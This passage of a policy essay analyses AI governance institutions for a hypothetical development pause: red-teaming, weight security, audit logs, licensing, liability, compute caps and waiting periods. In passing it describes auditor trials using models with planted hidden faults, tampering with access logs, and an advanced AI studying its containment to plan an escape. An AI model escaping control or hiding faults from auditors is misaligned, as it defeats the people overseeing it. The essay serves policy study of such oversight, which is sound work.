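| External red-teaming | Mostly before release | Independent evaluators | They find faults that someone planted in a test model |
| Weight security | Before a theft | Developers, with state help at the top levels | Hired attackers fail to steal a decoy |
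| Audit logs | While systems run | Developers, with an outsider holding the hashes | Outsiders can reconstruct a staged incident |
| Incident reporting | After a failure | Developers and a government office | Reports match a sample of the logs |
| Liability | After harm | Legislatures, courts and insurers | Each developer has a signed policy and a share in a pool |

Developers can start on weight security, logs and incident reporting on the first day of a pause, with their own staff and money. Licensing and strict liability need a new law, and outside testing needs experts, most of whom work for the industry.

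Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and observe that no structure connects the people who hold them. Licensing is meant to provide the authority to stop, though a court can sometimes order a halt too. They argue that anyone who claims this authority should name a person, give a date, provide a number that others can measure, and point to a stop that somebody has used or tested. A licensing office could name the official who can refuse a model, say when that power took effect, publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, and hold back a real model at least once, even if only as a drill.

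None of the six prepares the people a dangerous model might harm. Anthropic covers this in the second part of its June 2026 policy framework, where it calls for public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

### What each one needs from the others

A licensing office relies on evidence that other people produce. Without outside testers it has only the developer's account, and without incident reports it can't compare a new model with older ones. Auditors need logs to see what a model did when nobody was testing it, and a secure way to study its weights. Courts need logs and incident reports to establish which model caused the harm and what the managers knew.

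Weight security and logs depend on each other. An assessor needs access records to confirm who opened the weights, and an intruder can alter those records if they are kept on a poorly defended machine. Sending hashes of the records to an outsider from the start would at least make the changes detectable.

Testing, security, incident reporting and liability all use the logs directly, and licensing uses them through the auditors. This shared reliance makes the protection weaker than it looks. Suppose auditors and incident investigators each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose they read the same logs, and the fault doesn't appear in them 10% of the time. If each group still misses 20% of faults overall, it misses about 11% of those that do appear in the logs. Both groups then miss the fault about 11%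 of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11²), rather than 4%. A second record from an independent source, such as a cloud company, may therefore be worth more than a third team reading the same logs.

Companies have been vague about these shared foundations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework OpenAI proposed for describing how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on.

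### A pause that starts in January 2027

Suppose a pause begins on 1 January 2027 under a law that creates every power the six institutions need, including strict liability. That date is unrealistic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the Democrats could push an AI bill through the new Congress over the next few years, but that the White House may not welcome it. A later start would move every date below by the same amount.

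The durations are guesses, based on earlier examples where possible. As in the Alder example, the licensing office opens after 12 months and takes another 18 to write its rules. It then spends six months reviewing an existing model. The first audits take six months, which is how long Anthropic's framework would give developers to hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Building SL4 defences takes a year. The test attack also takes a year, because RAND's definition gives the attackers that long.

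| Task | Can start after | Takes | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 for existing models | Start of the pause | 6 months | July 2027 |
| Audit logs, including a staged incident | Start of the pause | 9 months | October 2027 |
| First audit of each company | SL3 and logs | 6 months | April 2028 |
| A year of incident reports, checked against logs | Logs | 12 months | October 2028 |
| Insurance and an industry pool | First audits | 6 months | October 2028 |
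| SL4, including a test attack | SL3 | 24 months | July 2029 |
| Licensing office, rules and a trial review | Start of the pause | 36 months | January 2030 |

Licensing delays the restart, and it could take much longer. If the office took four years to write its rules, the average GAO found, it would finish the trial review in July 2032.

Congress could speed this up by putting the office in an existing agency and writing the first rules into the law. If the office opened after six months and had interim rules six months later, it could begin the trial review when the first audits ended in April 2028 and publish its decision that October. But this would let companies restart only six months earlier, because they would still be waiting for SL4 until July 2029.

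To finish everything by October 2028, the government would also have to cut the test attack from twelve months to three, which would reveal less about what an attacker could do in a year. Four tasks would then end in the same month, 21 months into the pause, so finishing any sooner would require shortening all four. Lawmakers who want a short pause should therefore give priority to rules and secure buildings. Evaluators attract more attention but can be in place quickly, as when Anthropic had a team in its offices about a month after promising one.

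The schedule has no row for learning how to make powerful AI safe. MIRI's researchers think that could take decades, in which case the other dates would not determine when the pause could be lifted.

### Can institutions stand in for knowledge?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development depends on progress in making new abilities safe, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold development back. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. The six institutions mostly help with judging risk and holding development back, and don't themselves make a model safe.

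People who would lift the pause once the institutions work can argue that researchers will gain the missing knowledge by working under those institutions. In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, researchers should build slightly stronger models under supervision and study what goes wrong, while the institutions limit the damage from each mistake. Recombinant DNA research restarted in this way.

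MIRI's researchers and others reply that supervision works only if the supervisors can recognise a safe system. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that many years of slowdown are necessary, and doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for future ones. The comparison with DNA research is also weak here, because bacteria could not study their containment and plan an escape, as an advanced AI might.

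METR's verdict on Anthropic partly supports the sceptics, because it rested mainly on what current models can't do. But it doesn't show that finding a firmer basis will take decades. For now, working institutions could justify a restart with models whose limits evaluators can demonstrate. A more capable model would need a different safety argument.

### The dispute over safety cases

A developer would make that argument in a safety case, and outside auditors would decide whether it was good enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this to fail because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover predicts that companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with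 a stamp of approval".

Westover also objects to making deployment the point of decision:

- A company with poor security can lose its methods to a thief without deploying anything.
- A halt that begins only when danger is close may come too late, because companies may not be able to stop as quickly as they expected.
- Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, and a last-minute halt leaves little time to negotiate.
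- If a bad result can block a model, its developer has a reason to run fewer risky tests, so the public may underestimate what models can do.

The other institutions address much of this list. SL4 security reduces the risk of theft, a licence for internal use applies before customers get access, and a regulator can set a minimum amount of testing. But no institution can assess an argument that nobody knows how to make, so the main objection remains.

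The AI Futures Project rejects safety cases only for now. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (August 2026) call a risk limit enforced by outside assessors their best guess at the ideal system, but they put it last of four options because it needs the most preparation. Westover would slow development by cruder means first and use the time to develop a science of risk assessment. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, supports letting the government block models even though its judgements will be disputed, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

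A government could test Westover's prediction during the pause. It could give auditors a mixture of sound safety cases and cases for models with a deliberately hidden dangerous fault, then count how many of the faulty models' cases they approve. The exercise should include a deadline and a developer's lawyers, since Westover expects much of the trouble to come from pressure.

### Amodei's five principles

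Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His November essay proposes a law with five elements instead:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
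2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. The government would pace the frontier as a whole. Lifland reports that Amodei would do this by blocking models that reach set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security, and has less faith in caps on research compute.

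The government could use a defined procedure to block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Companies would be liable for negligence, but they might still be unable to pay for all the harm they caused (the judgment-proof problem).

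Unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, Amodei's plan would let development continue while the government built the institutions, and officials would have to show why a model should stop. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Tests can show that a model could cause such harm, but rarely that the harm is imminent. The broader standard in the November essay is more useful to a regulator.

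Anthropic has also begun to slow itself down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure weights and improve alignment, and says it will wait longer if necessary. As with OpenAI's pause in training, the company itself decides when it has met its conditions.

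### Limits on research compute and waiting periods

A compute cap limits the share of a developer's chips that can go toward making models more capable, and a waiting period limits which models may help with that work. Auditors have to check what the chips are doing, but nobody has to decide whether a model is safe, so a government could introduce either measure before it had competent safety assessors.

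The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time each would gain. In the table, "AI researcher" means a system that could fully automate AI research, and "white-collar AI" means one that could do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One training run postponed by six weeks | Other research continues | 2–3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day wait | The developer keeps it up while AI speeds up AI research | About 2 weeks for an AI researcher, 4 weeks for white-collar AI |
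| 60–90 day wait | From January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months for an AI researcher, 3.5–5 months for white-collar AI |
| 15% cap on research compute | From January 2027 | About a year before an intelligence explosion |

These figures are forecasts from a model. Those for the waits and the postponed run are medians, and Lifland says those for the 60–90 day wait are highly uncertain. Lifland also calls it generous to assume that the wait would apply to every improvement, since Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. The figure for the cap comes from Larsen and Dean, who call it rough. It also refers to a different event, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

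Amodei calls the six-week postponement "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, its effect is a few days. Both can be right, since Anthropic may lose much of its commercial lead in six weeks, but the delay may hardly change when dangerous abilities arrive if the company's research continues in the meantime.

The cap gains more time because it is much stricter. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable, so a 15% cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. Larsen and Dean still think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more lasting agreement in place.

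Developers could cheat on both the compute cap and the waiting period. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs such as compute are fairly easy to game. On the website for their proposal, Larsen and Dean agree that basic reporting would not be robust enough, but argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the developer's total compute, a company that reports using 15%, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, which is 40% over the limit. A waiting period needs the same checks because, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a developer could run the new model on unmonitored chips. A developer could also split one large improvement into several smaller ones, none significant enough to trigger the waiting period.

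Another option from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues avoids the need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A developer would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on work whose code and results it publishes, with few exceptions. That would leave at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have little reason to use the published share for commercially valuable research, because their rivals could read the results.

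Caps on AI R&D compute also work well with waiting periods. The post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. It recommends both if politics allows, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run. Leicht would combine limits on inputs, safety requirements and speed limits in sequence.

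A government could use this sequence to lift a pause in stages. On the schedule above, tested logs and the first audits would be ready by April 2028, and these would be enough to enforce a cap. Companies could then resume small experiments under the cap, but could train stronger models only after they had reached SL4 and the licensing office was working.

### Lost benefits and a pause that never ends

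The strongest reason not to pause is that people would die or stay poor without what AI could have provided. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to a great many deaths. Leicht thinks halting progress and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder, and prefers a speed that governments can adjust.

Some fear that development would never resume after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress now depends on a surge of investment, that a pause would scare investors away, and that their money would be hard to win back. KatjaGrace (2026) replies in *Live disagreements with people around me* that people are unlikely to forget about a technology this valuable, and that the stakes of regulating too little are far higher.

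Past moratoria offer some evidence for each view. Two of the three ended within months, but the most dangerous virus research now faces a ban on federal funding. AI has far richer backers than virology did, and they could press for a restart if they stayed. Whether they stayed would depend partly on whether companies could pay their debts by continuing to sell existing models, which a law could allow.

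### The China objection

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The dates support this worry, since Westover puts the American lead at several months and the schedule above takes 21 to 36 months. If Chinese developers kept working, they would probably pass the Americans long before the restart.

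The objection is weaker against a cap than against a full halt. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is computing power, about nine times China's. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If a cap limited the American lab to using 15% of its compute for research, it would have 0.15 × 3.5 ≈ 0.53 units of research compute for each unit of total compute the Chinese lab owns. A Chinese lab that used 64% of its compute for research would have 0.64. The American lab would be somewhat behind in research compute, but under a full halt it would have none.

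Parrack adds that the American lead isn't real if China can steal American weights and methods, so time spent on security helps preserve it. Chinese developers also learn from American models and would have less to copy if those models stopped improving. Both points favour slowing down, but they don't show that the United States could stop alone for three years and stay ahead.

A long pause therefore seems to need China's cooperation. Hal Brands also makes reciprocal Chinese restraint a requirement in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). Beijing has so far dismissed calls to slow down as "fearmongering". However, in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Leicht and Singer think China's position may change as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

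One way to find out whether others would pause is to stop first, on the condition that they follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes this for a single company. The company would move its researchers to alignment and products, and would resume training if nobody else paused. Lifland similarly recommends that the United States pause, try hard to negotiate, and resume as slowly as possible if China is determined to race. A government that did this would need a second condition for ending the pause, because the pause could end before the six institutions were finished.

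### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Many of these disputes are about facts, and evidence could narrow them.

| Question | Competing answers | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How long will it take to learn to make powerful AI safe? | A year or two would help greatly; many years; decades | Whether safety methods keep working on stronger models, and why evaluators rate the risk as low |
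| Would auditors stop a dangerous model? | Yes, with enough access; no, pressure would win | Trials with planted faults, and a record of real refusals |
| How much time would caps and waits buy? | Days to about a year | Measured progress at companies that adopt them |
| Would China overtake the United States? | Yes, within months; not if the US keeps its compute advantage | Counts of chips, tests of each country's best models, and known thefts |
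| Would a pause ever end? | Investors would leave for good; demand would bring them back | Investment and revenue during a short pause |

Some of this evidence would arrive only after the decision, because nobody can observe a three-year pause before choosing one. But Anthropic's 14-day wait can show fairly soon how much even a short delay slows research.

People could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to resume. Suppose advanced AI would save 20 million lives a year and a one-year pause would delay it by a year. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.25 percentage points. A three-year pause would have to reduce it by 0.75 points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a long pause for a much smaller reduction. Someone who agrees with wolajacy that never building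 superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction might refuse even a short pause if it could become permanent.

The proposals differ widely in how much risk they would allow. PauseAI has asked for a guarantee of safety. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give an example of a limit that a regulator might enforce, which is less than 1% existential risk a month. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12). Research can't determine which limit is right, though polls, elections and votes in Congress can show how much risk people are willing to accept.

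Regulators have set such limits before. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk far better than anyone can estimate a frontier model's, so a figure in an AI law would look more precise than it was. But if legislators don't set a limit, the official who signs the licence will have to choose one.
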